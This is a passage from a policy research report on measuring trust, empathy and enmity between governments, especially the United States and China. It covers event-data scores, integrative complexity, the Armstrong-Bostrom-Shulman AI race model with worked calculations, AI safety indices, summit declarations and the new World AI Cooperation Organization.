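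The model then gives every country a position in an unobserved "social space". Countries that interact a lot are close together, and so are countries that interact with the same partners, so the model can estimate a score even for two governments that seldom appear in the news together. The model also adjusts for some countries getting far more press coverage than others. The final score is e to the power of minus the distance, so it is 1 at a distance of zero, 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. Each pair of countries has one score for affinity and another for antipathy.

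The two scores tend to rise together, because governments that deal with each other a lot have both more agreements and more quarrels. Lamberova therefore also calculates how much affinity a pair has beyond what its antipathy would predict. In 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea, Russia's affinity towards the United States was higher than expected. She attributes this to the Minsk II accords, talks in Vienna, and a meeting between Presidents Obama and Putin. These were real diplomatic contacts, but they took place because relations had become dangerous, so the score should not be read as a measure of trust.

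She tested the scores by using them to predict trade in the following year. Higher affinity in the network predicted more trade and higher antipathy predicted less, while the S-score had no significant effect. The comparison is loose, because the S-score was available for only about 7,500 observations, compared with 59,000 for the new measures. Trade is also an odd test of trust between governments, because a company may sell to a country that its own government distrusts if the customer pays in advance.

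Lamberova compared the network scores for affinity and antipathy with Gallup polls of American opinion of the Russian and British governments between 2006 and 2015. Both scores correlated positively with approval and with disapproval, so they may reflect how much two countries interact more than whether they get on. The network scores were better at showing lasting hostility than a simpler measure based on direct events. Antipathy between North and South Korea stayed high throughout the period, whereas the simpler measure mainly registered particular crises, such as the sinking of a South Korean warship in 2010.

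*Measuring state security relationships* (2025) introduces a "security position score", which concentrates on the security side of foreign policy. Security is the right area for an agreement about dangerous technology, and focusing on it avoids counting routine votes on fisheries or culture. But states that face the same enemy tend to take similar positions on security, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1942, and the score can't show whether they would still cooperate once the enemy was gone.

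### Asking people

Of these methods, only surveys involve asking people about their attitudes. The British Council's *Trust in international relations, public diplomacy and soft power* reviews the research and data on trust between countries, including the link between public opinion and foreign policy. Public opinion can make an agreement easier or harder to ratify, and it may predict how a legislature will react to one. Public opinion is weaker evidence of what the officials who negotiate and monitor agreements believe.

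Survey questions are also often too general to measure trust. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 77% of American adults had an unfavourable view of China, down from 81% a year earlier. These figures don't show how many Americans trust China to keep an agreement, because someone may dislike its government and still expect it to keep one that serves its interests.

Bauer's definition suggests a better question, such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that China would keep a limit on AI training for a year if it could break the limit secretly?" He reports that people have little trouble expressing simple expectations as probabilities. The answers would be on the same scale as Kydd's threshold. The survey should go to the few dozen officials who advise on such decisions, but they would have good reasons not to answer honestly. For example, a negotiator who admits to trusting the other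 side has a harder time demanding inspections.

### The United States and China

None of these data sets is recent enough to cover the talks on AI that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. The 2026 release of the similarity data covers alliances up to 2018 and votes up to 2022, and Lamberova's events end in 2016. SDSN's count of votes runs to 2025, when the United States opposed nearly every other country. China usually votes with the majority, so a similarity score for the two would have been very low that year, but it would have been little evidence about China in particular and no sign that the two would agree to talk about AI a year later.

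Event data would change as soon as the announcement was made, since visits and agreements count as positive. Events that the two governments understand differently would be harder to score. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan as speaker of the US House of Representatives. Most Americans thought it was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a serious escalation. A data set that assigns one intensity to each type of event can reflect at most one of these readings, so it misses the difference between them, which is a large part of the mistrust.

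A hedging measure gives the most informative result, though not an encouraging one. The September statements let each side keep every protection it had, including American export controls on advanced chips, so by Keating and Ruzicka's standard the talks are not evidence of trust. They aren't evidence of hostility either, since two states that trusted each other completely might start the same way. A draft agreement would be the first real evidence, because it would show what each side was willing to leave unprotected.

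Predicting what either government would do under such an agreement would require an estimate of *p* for that specific promise, as well as the payoffs as each government sees them. No existing measure supplies either. The payoffs may also matter more than the trust. If each government believed that being exploited on AI would be worth −4, it would need to be 86% sure that the other would hold back before agreeing to do the same. If inspectors could catch 90% of cheating in time, 24% would be enough. No plausible change in opinion polls or voting patterns would close a gap of that size. A government preparing for negotiations would therefore learn more from testing whether inspectors can find a hidden training run than from any of the available scores.

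## Measuring empathy between rivals

Researchers use "empathy" to mean either an accurate understanding of a rival's fears and aims or the weight someone gives to the rival's welfare. Both matter in an AI race, because each side has to guess how the other sees the race, and the payoffs depend partly on how much each side minds the other winning. Understanding doesn't imply goodwill, since a good poker player understands opponents very well and uses that to take their money.

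### Understanding how a rival sees things

The psychologist Ralph White urged Americans to practise "realistic empathy" towards the Soviet Union, Vietnam and Iraq. Consistent Life Network's *Using Empathy during a New Cold War* quotes his definition of empathy as "simply understanding the thoughts and feelings of others", which doesn't require sympathy. White used empathy to give a rational account of Soviet actions, though a reviewer in Peace Magazine pointed out that he knew more about the American public than about the Soviet one.

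Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, describe a more specific ability, "security dilemma sensibility". In a security dilemma, a government can't be sure whether a rival is arming for defence or attack, and has to decide how to respond. Security dilemma sensibility is the intention and capacity to see that fear may be driving the rival, and that one's own actions may be causing that fear. Their example is Gorbachev, whose military concessions they attribute to his growing understanding of how threatening Soviet forces looked to the West. They also stress that no government can ever fully know what another country's leaders think and feel.

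Understanding a rival can serve self-interest. Hinck and Cullen give the example of the Carter administration's talks with China in *Decoding the Adversary*. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, both knew that China wanted to counter Soviet influence. Vance discussed the Soviet Union in measured terms and made no progress. Brzezinski called the Soviet Union a threat to global security and shared intelligence on its missile sites, and relations with China improved.

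### Scoring how leaders think

Integrative complexity comes closest to measuring this understanding. Trained readers score each paragraph of a text from 1 to 7, based on how many viewpoints the writer recognises and how well the writer connects them. The criteria below come from *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* (Suedfeld, 2010), and the examples are invented.

| Score | What the reader looks for | Example about AI |
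|---|---|---|
| 1 | one simple rule, without qualification | "They want to dominate us, so we must win." |
| 3 | different viewpoints, accepted as legitimate | "We fear their laboratories, and they have reason to fear ours." |
| 5 | viewpoints combined into something none of them gives alone | "Each side's secrecy frightens the other, so limits that both can check would protect us better than hiding our work." |
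| 7 | a general principle that explains how several levels of the problem affect one another | an account of how fear abroad, elections at home and the pace of research drive each other |

A score of 2, 4 or 6 means that a paragraph partly reaches the next level. Researchers pick paragraphs at random, remove as many clues to the author and date as they can, and shuffle them. Readers qualify by closely matching expert scores on a test set, and a second reader checks 10% to 20% of the paragraphs. These precautions make readers less likely to score a speech as simple because they know a war followed it.

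The score depends on the structure of an argument, not its content, so an elaborate plan for a surprise attack can score higher than a sincere plea for peace. An argument also doesn't have to consider the rival's viewpoint to score well. A minister who carefully weighs jobs against energy prices at home can score 5 without mentioning another country. Another minister may describe the rival's fears at length but get them wrong.

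### Crises that ended in war

The best-known result comes from *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977), which scored the integrative complexity of leaders' messages in two crises that ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) and three that ended peacefully (Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). Complexity was significantly lower in the crises that ended in war. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) adds that complexity fell between the early phase and the climax of both war crises, while it held steady or rose in the peaceful ones.

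The pattern is striking, but it is based on only five crises. Even if changes in complexity had nothing to do with war, there would be a one in ten chance that the two crises with the steepest falls were the two that ended in war. Scoring more messages from each crisis makes the averages more precise, but the sample is still five crises.

The first replication, *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977), used more data. It scored United Nations speeches on the Middle East from 20 of the years between 1947 and 1976. Complexity was lower in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, except in Soviet speeches, and fell most in Israeli speeches. Israeli and Arab speeches also scored low in 1976, which the researchers thought might reflect the civil war in Lebanon or predict a major new war. Egypt's president flew to Jerusalem in November 1977,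 and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979. Israel invaded southern Lebanon in 1978, but a forecast of another war between Israel and Egypt based on the 1976 scores would have been wrong.

Later work suggests that complexity may respond to events more than it shapes them. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, studied leaders of the three main great powers. Low complexity preceded the events that set off crises, and leaders with low complexity responded more extremely. But the link with extreme responses was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for whether the crisis began with violence and how grave the threat was. A violent start seems to go with both simpler speech and harsher action, so speech adds little to a forecast if the forecaster already knows how the crisis began.

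The score also falls when a leader is exhausted. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee scored 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 and 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army ran short of men and supplies. Suedfeld's explanation is that complex thought uses up time and attention, so a leader under prolonged stress may look for a simple way out, which in a crisis can mean attacking. If he is right, a falling score may be a useful warning about the leader's condition, even if it shows nothing about his opinion of the enemy.

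Suedfeld and his students did most of the early studies, as he notes in his review, *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010). Other psychologists have since used the measure, but independent tests on crises chosen in advance would be more convincing than further studies of famous wars.

### Scoring by computer

Human scoring is slow, so a government that wanted to follow a rival's statements every day would prefer software. Such software usually counts words. Profiler Plus, for example, treats words such as "possibly" as signs of complex thought and words such as "certainly" as signs of simple thought. When Suedfeld compared its scores with human scores for the same passages, the two agreed weakly at low levels of complexity and not at all at high ones. In the months around the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, the human scores for Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili,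 closely followed the rise and fall of tension, but the program's did not.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the program's designers meant it to profile a leader's stable personality, not to follow a crisis. But Suedfeld also reports that several attempts to automate the 1-to-7 scale itself had failed by 2010. The University of Maryland's *Predicting Terrorist Attacks by Automating Integrative Complexity* (2017) proposed training software on the writings of extremist groups to predict attacks months ahead.

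Language models are better suited to this work than word counts, since they can take account of how the parts of an argument fit together. A researcher who uses one needs to compare its scores with those of trained readers on new passages, because the scoring manual dates from 1992 and its examples may be in the model's training data. The comparison should include plenty of passages at the higher levels, where word counts fail.

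Language models may also make the measure easier to manipulate. An official can ask one to add opposing viewpoints to a speech, and the score will rise without any change in how the leader thinks.

### Speeches, private remarks and goodwill

Leaders choose their public words for effect. In *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995) found that American leaders' private remarks during the crisis were significantly more complex than their public statements. A rival who scored only the public statements would have underestimated the complexity of the leaders' thinking. The scores may still be useful if the gap between public and private stays roughly constant, but a leader preparing a surprise has good reason to change it.

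By the usual account, Kennedy's hawks wanted to bomb Cuba and his doves wanted to negotiate, but the same study found no significant difference in the complexity of their thinking. Lee's record is another reason not to read complexity as goodwill, since he did best against Union generals who scored much lower than he did.

### Testing understanding directly

A better test would check whether one side's picture of the other is true. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) did this with 839 people in the United States. Half rated climate change or illegal immigration on nine kinds of possible harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The others guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from people who really were worried, and compared the results with random guessing.

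People who shared the worry guessed better than chance. Guesses by those who didn't share it fell inside the range less often than random guesses would have, although their misses were closer to it than random misses. These people seem to have tried, but with the wrong idea of what worried people think. Answering questions about the others' emotions first did not significantly improve people's guesses.

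A government that considers its own AI programme harmless is like the people who didn't share the worry. It may think hard about why its rival is afraid and still get the reasons wrong. The participants were ordinary Americans guessing about people who were not their adversaries, so officials might do better or worse. Researchers could run the same test on Chinese and American AI specialists, with each group rating its own fears and guessing the other's.

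Greater understanding might not lead to more cooperation. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Kai Quek, Ryan Brutger and Joshua Kertzer ran parallel experiments in China and the United States and found that asking people to take the other side's perspective can backfire when they feel that their own identity or goals are under threat. In a monograph published by the US Army, Abbe (2026) also examines the risks of perspective-taking between the two countries. If a rival does want to dominate, someone who understands its aims should become more cautious.

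### The enmity parameter

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put a number on how much a team minds another team winning, and call it enmity. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. With enmity *e*, a team's payoffs are:

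- its own AI comes first and is safe: 1
- a rival's AI comes first and is safe: 1 − *e*
- the first AI causes a disaster: 0

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is only partly the opposite of empathy, because it combines ill will with self-interest. A team may dread a rival's victory because it hates the rival, would lose its own market, or fears what the rival would do with the technology.

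Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, enmity is 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* = 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team wants to change. The general solution is

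*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is larger than 1

The chance of disaster in this example is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would have been 0.5 if both had chosen full safety, so the race is a coordination failure. If enmity falls to 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

The table gives the chance of disaster with µ at 1, worked out from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

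| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. When teams know only their own capability, weak ones take the most risk because they can't win otherwise. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its safety level to 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it has nothing to gain. With a smaller lead, the leader would have to take more risk.

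According to the paper's summary, danger increases the more teams know about capabilities. The table supports this only in part. Ignorance is always safest, but at an enmity of 0.5, full information is safer than private information. The claim is also only about knowledge of capabilities, and the teams in the model have no way to agree on a safety level and check it. Inspections that let each side verify the other's precautions could make an agreement possible, so the model is not an argument against them.

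Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. The main exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because the best of five is less likely to be weak. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries. With 72 teams, µ and enmity both at 1 and no information, the formula gives a 99% chance of disaster. But it gives each team the same chance of winning, which is far from true of an industry with a few leaders.

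The model also assumes that teams know each other's enmity, and a small extension shows what can happen when one team is wrong. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, µ is 1 and there is no information about capability, both should choose full safety. But if A wrongly believes that B is a fierce rival that will choose a safety level of 0.5, A's best reply is to lower its own safety to about 0.67. If B stays at full safety, A wins 78% of the time, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 26%. The whole increase comes from A misjudging B, so in this case better understanding would remove the danger without changing how much either team cares about the other.

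### Later race models

Other models change who suffers from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams develop AI over many rounds, and each can ignore safety rules or follow them, which costs money and slows it down. A disaster hurts only a team that ignored the rules. This fits a company whose product fails, but not a system that threatens everyone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that people discover the unsafe work and refuse to use the product. A team that could lose customers this way has a reason to be careful, however much it dislikes its rivals.

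At the other extreme, players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) race and deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. A shared disaster does little to deter a player who expects the rival to cause it anyway. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the prospect of a severe enough catastrophe makes each state pause. Which result applies probably depends on whether one side's restraint makes the world noticeably safer, in which case fear of a catastrophe can stop a race.

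Expectations matter more in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. At intermediate levels of hazard, as in an assurance game, racing is stable and so is "pacing", which means slowing down to let safety catch up. Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patience all favour pacing. But racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can at full speed.

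Armstrong and colleagues also leave out how speed affects safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. They will then know less when the next generation arrives, even if no company deliberately neglects safety.

### Estimating enmity

No published estimate of *e* seems to exist for particular states or AI companies. The closest work is a study of tariffs, *A World Trading System For Whom?* (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2025). A large country can use tariffs to push down the prices of its imports, which benefits its own residents at foreigners' expense. If it stops raising a tariff when costing foreigners another dollar would bring its own residents 75 cents, it is acting as if a dollar to a foreigner were worth 75 cents to a resident.

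Adão and colleagues applied this idea to 28 trading partners and 5,113 products, using 2001 tariffs, and found an average weight of 0.75. Countries that gave others a high weight tended to receive a high weight themselves. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *A World Trading System for Whom?*, the United States gave its partners somewhat more weight than they gave it.

Subtracting 0.75 from 1 to estimate enmity between states would be valid only if a rival's victory in itself brought a state no benefit or harm, and if the state valued control of a powerful AI as it values a dollar of trade. The result, about 0.25, would be low enough to remove the danger from a two-team race with no information. Adão and colleagues call the weights "as-if" altruism, because trade rules and fear of retaliation can produce them without any concern for foreigners. Fear of retaliation would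 disappear if the winner of an AI race became too powerful to punish.

Surveys can separate some of these motives. *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2021) varied which countries gained or lost from a trade policy and found that Americans chose what was best for Americans over what produced the largest total gain. Another experiment, by Eddy Yeung and Quek and described on the University of Hong Kong page, found that people want to gain more than their trading partner when both sides gain, but that concern for the partner offsets this desire when the partner is losing. Researchers could ask the public about a rival's safe AI in a similar experiment, though the people who run AI programmes may answer differently.

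Ownership offers some evidence of empathy between companies. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) reports that about 90 investors, or about 42% of OpenAI's investors, have put money into both companies. An investor who would make $2 billion if one company won and $1 billion if the other did has a financial enmity of 0.5. A founder who owns shares in only one company has a financial enmity close to 1, and founders usually have more say over safety than investors do. WIRED also reports that the two chief executives were the only ones among a dozen industry leaders at a summit who didn't link hands, which suggests that sharing investors hasn't made them friendly.

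Business deals can lower enmity too. ProMarket notes that SpaceX supplies computing power to Anthropic although the two compete. SpaceX therefore earns something from its rival's growth. Whether that would matter in a race depends on how the income compares with the value of winning.

The definition of enmity suggests a more direct method, which is to ask decision-makers to make a hypothetical choice between a rival's safe AI for certain and a gamble in which their own safe AI comes first with probability *p* and a disaster happens otherwise. The gamble is worth *p* and the rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, so someone who is indifferent at *p* = 0.7 has an enmity of 0.3. The question measures *e* in the units the model uses, but officials and executives might not answer it truthfully, because admitting to an enmity of 0.9 means admitting that they would accept almost a 90% chance of disaster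 to avoid losing.

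## Scoring governments on AI cooperation

Several research groups score governments using public records that anyone can check, such as whether a government has signed a declaration on AI or opened an institute to test AI systems. These actions are easier to observe than a leader's enmity. The scores deal with AI more directly than the Barometer or the UN indices do, but they mostly measure work that each country does on its own.

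### The Global Index for AI Safety

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to rating governments on joint work against the dangers of AI. It scores 40 countries from 0 to 100 on six pillars. Yi Zeng leads the institutions behind it, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The index uses the framework of the broader AGILE Index, which began with 14 countries in 2024, according to *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

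| Pillar | What counts |
|---|---|
| Governance environment | cybersecurity, and reported AI incidents, which lower the score |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, laboratories and networks |
| Governance instruments | laws and technical frameworks on AI safety |
| Research | papers and patents on AI safety |
| International participation | taking part in ten declarations, pledges and meetings |
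| Existential safety | government strategies, and grades for the country's AI companies |

The United States came first with 76.0, followed by Britain (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Only 12 countries scored above 40, and Peru came last with 15.8.

The pillar on international participation is based on ten items. Five involve governments, and one of these is the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The other five involve companies, scientists or civil society. The index adds up each country's items and converts the total to a score by comparing it with other countries' totals.

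| Country | Government items (of 5) | Other items (of 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Britain | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| China | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| France | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Russia | 0 | 1 | 1 |

China and France have the same total, but the French government joined all five official efforts while the Chinese government joined only two. Chinese scientists or companies took part in all five of the others. Those contacts may well matter, since three were meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discussed AI safety, but a scientist can't commit a government to anything. Russia and nine other countries have only one mark, which comes from the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction that individuals signed.

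All ten items date from 2023 and 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The index therefore gave the United States a perfect count in February 2025, the same month the US government refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Saudi Arabia, which had signed two of the ten texts, was recognized at a conference alongside that summit for coming 11th in the index, according to Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally*.

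The index also gives little credit for rules that countries make together. It counts 17 of its 40 countries as having AI safety laws or frameworks, and at least eight of these are outside the European Union. At most nine of the 13 EU members in the sample are therefore counted, although the EU's AI Act binds all 13. Denmark, an EU member, scores 19.1 overall, less than half of Saudi Arabia's 43.9. Yet the AI Act, which 27 governments negotiated and must now obey, is a much clearer case of cooperation than most of the ten items in the participation pillar.

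Government strategy makes up 60% of the last pillar, and the index records no such strategy in any of the 40 countries. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave AI companies for their plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Only the United States, Britain and China had graded companies, and the highest grade was Anthropic's D+.

The finding is easy to test, because one convincing government plan would refute it, but it depends on what counts as a plan. Britain had set up an institute to study the risks of advanced AI, which the index counts under national institutions instead. The finding is also hard to see in the overall score. If the six pillars count equally, a country with full marks on five of them and zero on existential safety would still score 83 out of 100.

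### Signatures at the AI summits

Counting signatures on summit declarations is simpler than building an index. The United States, China and Britain all signed the first declaration, but at each of the next two summits at least one of them did not sign.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
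| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | yes | no | yes |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 | no | yes | no |

The Paris figure comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, and other counts differ slightly. Britain said the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government gave no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. He also cautioned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI.

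The Paris declaration had more than twice as many signatories as the Seoul text, but each was signed by only one leading AI power. In Seoul, ministers committed to working out when a model's risks would be severe, whereas the Paris declaration focused on making AI inclusive and sustainable. This may be another case of the problem Downs and colleagues found in treaties, where a less demanding text attracts more countries. The count rose again at the 2026 summit in New Delhi, to 86 countries according to *AI Industry Insight*, an automated news digest whose figure needs better confirmation.

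None of these declarations is binding. A signature can still show what a government is willing to be associated with, which is why the refusals in Paris were informative. But a refusal by the country with the most advanced AI companies lowers the total by only one signature out of dozens.

### National rules

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* covers 135 countries and has no pillar for international participation. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) matches the index's indicators to the subjects of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, with only a dash beside "Development & International Cooperation". Leaving out international participation is reasonable for an index of domestic human rights, but it means a government could rank first after rejecting every international agreement on AI.

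The average score is about 35 out of 100. About 126 governments have made some kind of commitment, but researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active (45% in the Global South). That evidence shows that a government has begun to act, not that the action worked. The EU's AI Act, which counts for little in the Beijing index, accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the first edition.

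A third index shows how much the choice of indicators matters. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Its 37 detailed indicators include the supply of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and help for poorer countries with digital infrastructure. The United States (77.5) and China (71.4) score about the same as in the Beijing index. But Britain scores 74.6 in the Beijing index and somewhere between 45 and 58 in the Fudan one, while India scores 27.5 in the Beijing index and is in the same range as Britain in the Fudan one. The one-year gap between the two indices is unlikely to explain such large differences.

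Some researchers leave out the two leading powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines domestic rules in places that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

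Researchers disagree about whether this activity can influence the leading developers. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that middle powers can't constrain American companies and should concentrate on how people use AI at home. Others reply that companies which sign the EU's code of practice apply its safety measures to the model itself, so customers everywhere get the same protection. If that is right, a group of middle powers can change what a developer does without an agreement between the US and China. The Beijing index's count of participation would miss this influence, because it comes from access to a market rather than from attending meetings.

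### Mapping the organisations

China has also founded an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A month earlier, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, had compared the plan with 14 other AI governance arrangements. They score what each one emphasises with a formula:

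orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1. They also score how open membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body, and give one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Arrangement | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
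| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no established body focuses on development and admits any state without testing its political values. They predicted that most of its members would be developing countries, that it would set no political condition for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies.

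The first prediction looks right. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The aims Xinhua lists contain no political test either. The third prediction fits less well, since Brazil and Serbia belong to both groups.

The map helps show who is likely to join what, but none of its scores measures cooperation. Breadth describes the rules for joining, not the number of members, so WAICO scores 1.00 with 29 signatories and Bletchley 0.60 with 28 countries and the EU. The orientation formula also puts rights and safety on the same side. If the United States and China created a body to inspect each other's AI laboratories, and it scored full marks for safety and for respecting sovereignty and zero for everything else, its orientation would be 0, the same as the UN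 dialogue's.

WAICO has continued to grow. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, and the Foreign Ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according to an independent writer's account of a ministry briefing (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). The ministry expects the organisation to concentrate on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in the Global South. This work could do a lot of good, but it doesn't require any member to limit what it builds.

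### The United States and China

Official contact between the United States and China increased during 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, the two countries' negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this their first AI dialogue, although officials had met on the subject in Geneva in 2024. She also notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

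The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments announced the plan for regular talks and an incident channel in separate statements. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

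Trade in chips went in the opposite direction. In mid-September, Stan reported that chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not moving. On 19 November, nine days after Bessent's speech, a new American rule took effect. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In Keohane's terms, the controls are discord, whatever their merits for American security. A data set of events would include both the talks and the controls, and might show little change in the relationship.

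The rise in joint AI papers after 2010 suggests that researchers in the two countries have worked together far more than their governments have. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It found that international collaboration in machine learning was relatively concentrated, so a rising total of joint papers may come from a few close partnerships.

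Co-authorship shows that scientists in the two countries can still work together, which would help if their governments ever needed joint technical advice. But a paper on training models more cheaply counts as much as one on detecting a secret training run, even though cheaper training could speed up a race. In the Beijing index, China accounts for 28.8% of AI safety papers and the United States for 28.1%, but these national totals don't show how much of the work was joint. The number of safety papers with authors from both countries would be a more relevant indicator.

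Several of these measures have risen while the two governments have agreed on nothing binding.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of a summit declaration | 28 countries and the EU (2023) | 61 (2025) |
| Founding members of WAICO | 29 (July 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Countries with a national AI safety institution | none (before November 2023) | 9 (February 2025) |
| Joint American and Chinese AI papers | 2010 level | about four times as many (2021) |
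| Binding limits on AI between the United States and China | 0 | 0 |

The rows can change independently because different people control what they measure. A university can approve a joint paper, and a small country can join an organisation or open an institute, without either leading power giving anything up. A binding limit would require both governments to accept a restriction that their own companies and armed forces might oppose.

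### Agreeing on the facts first

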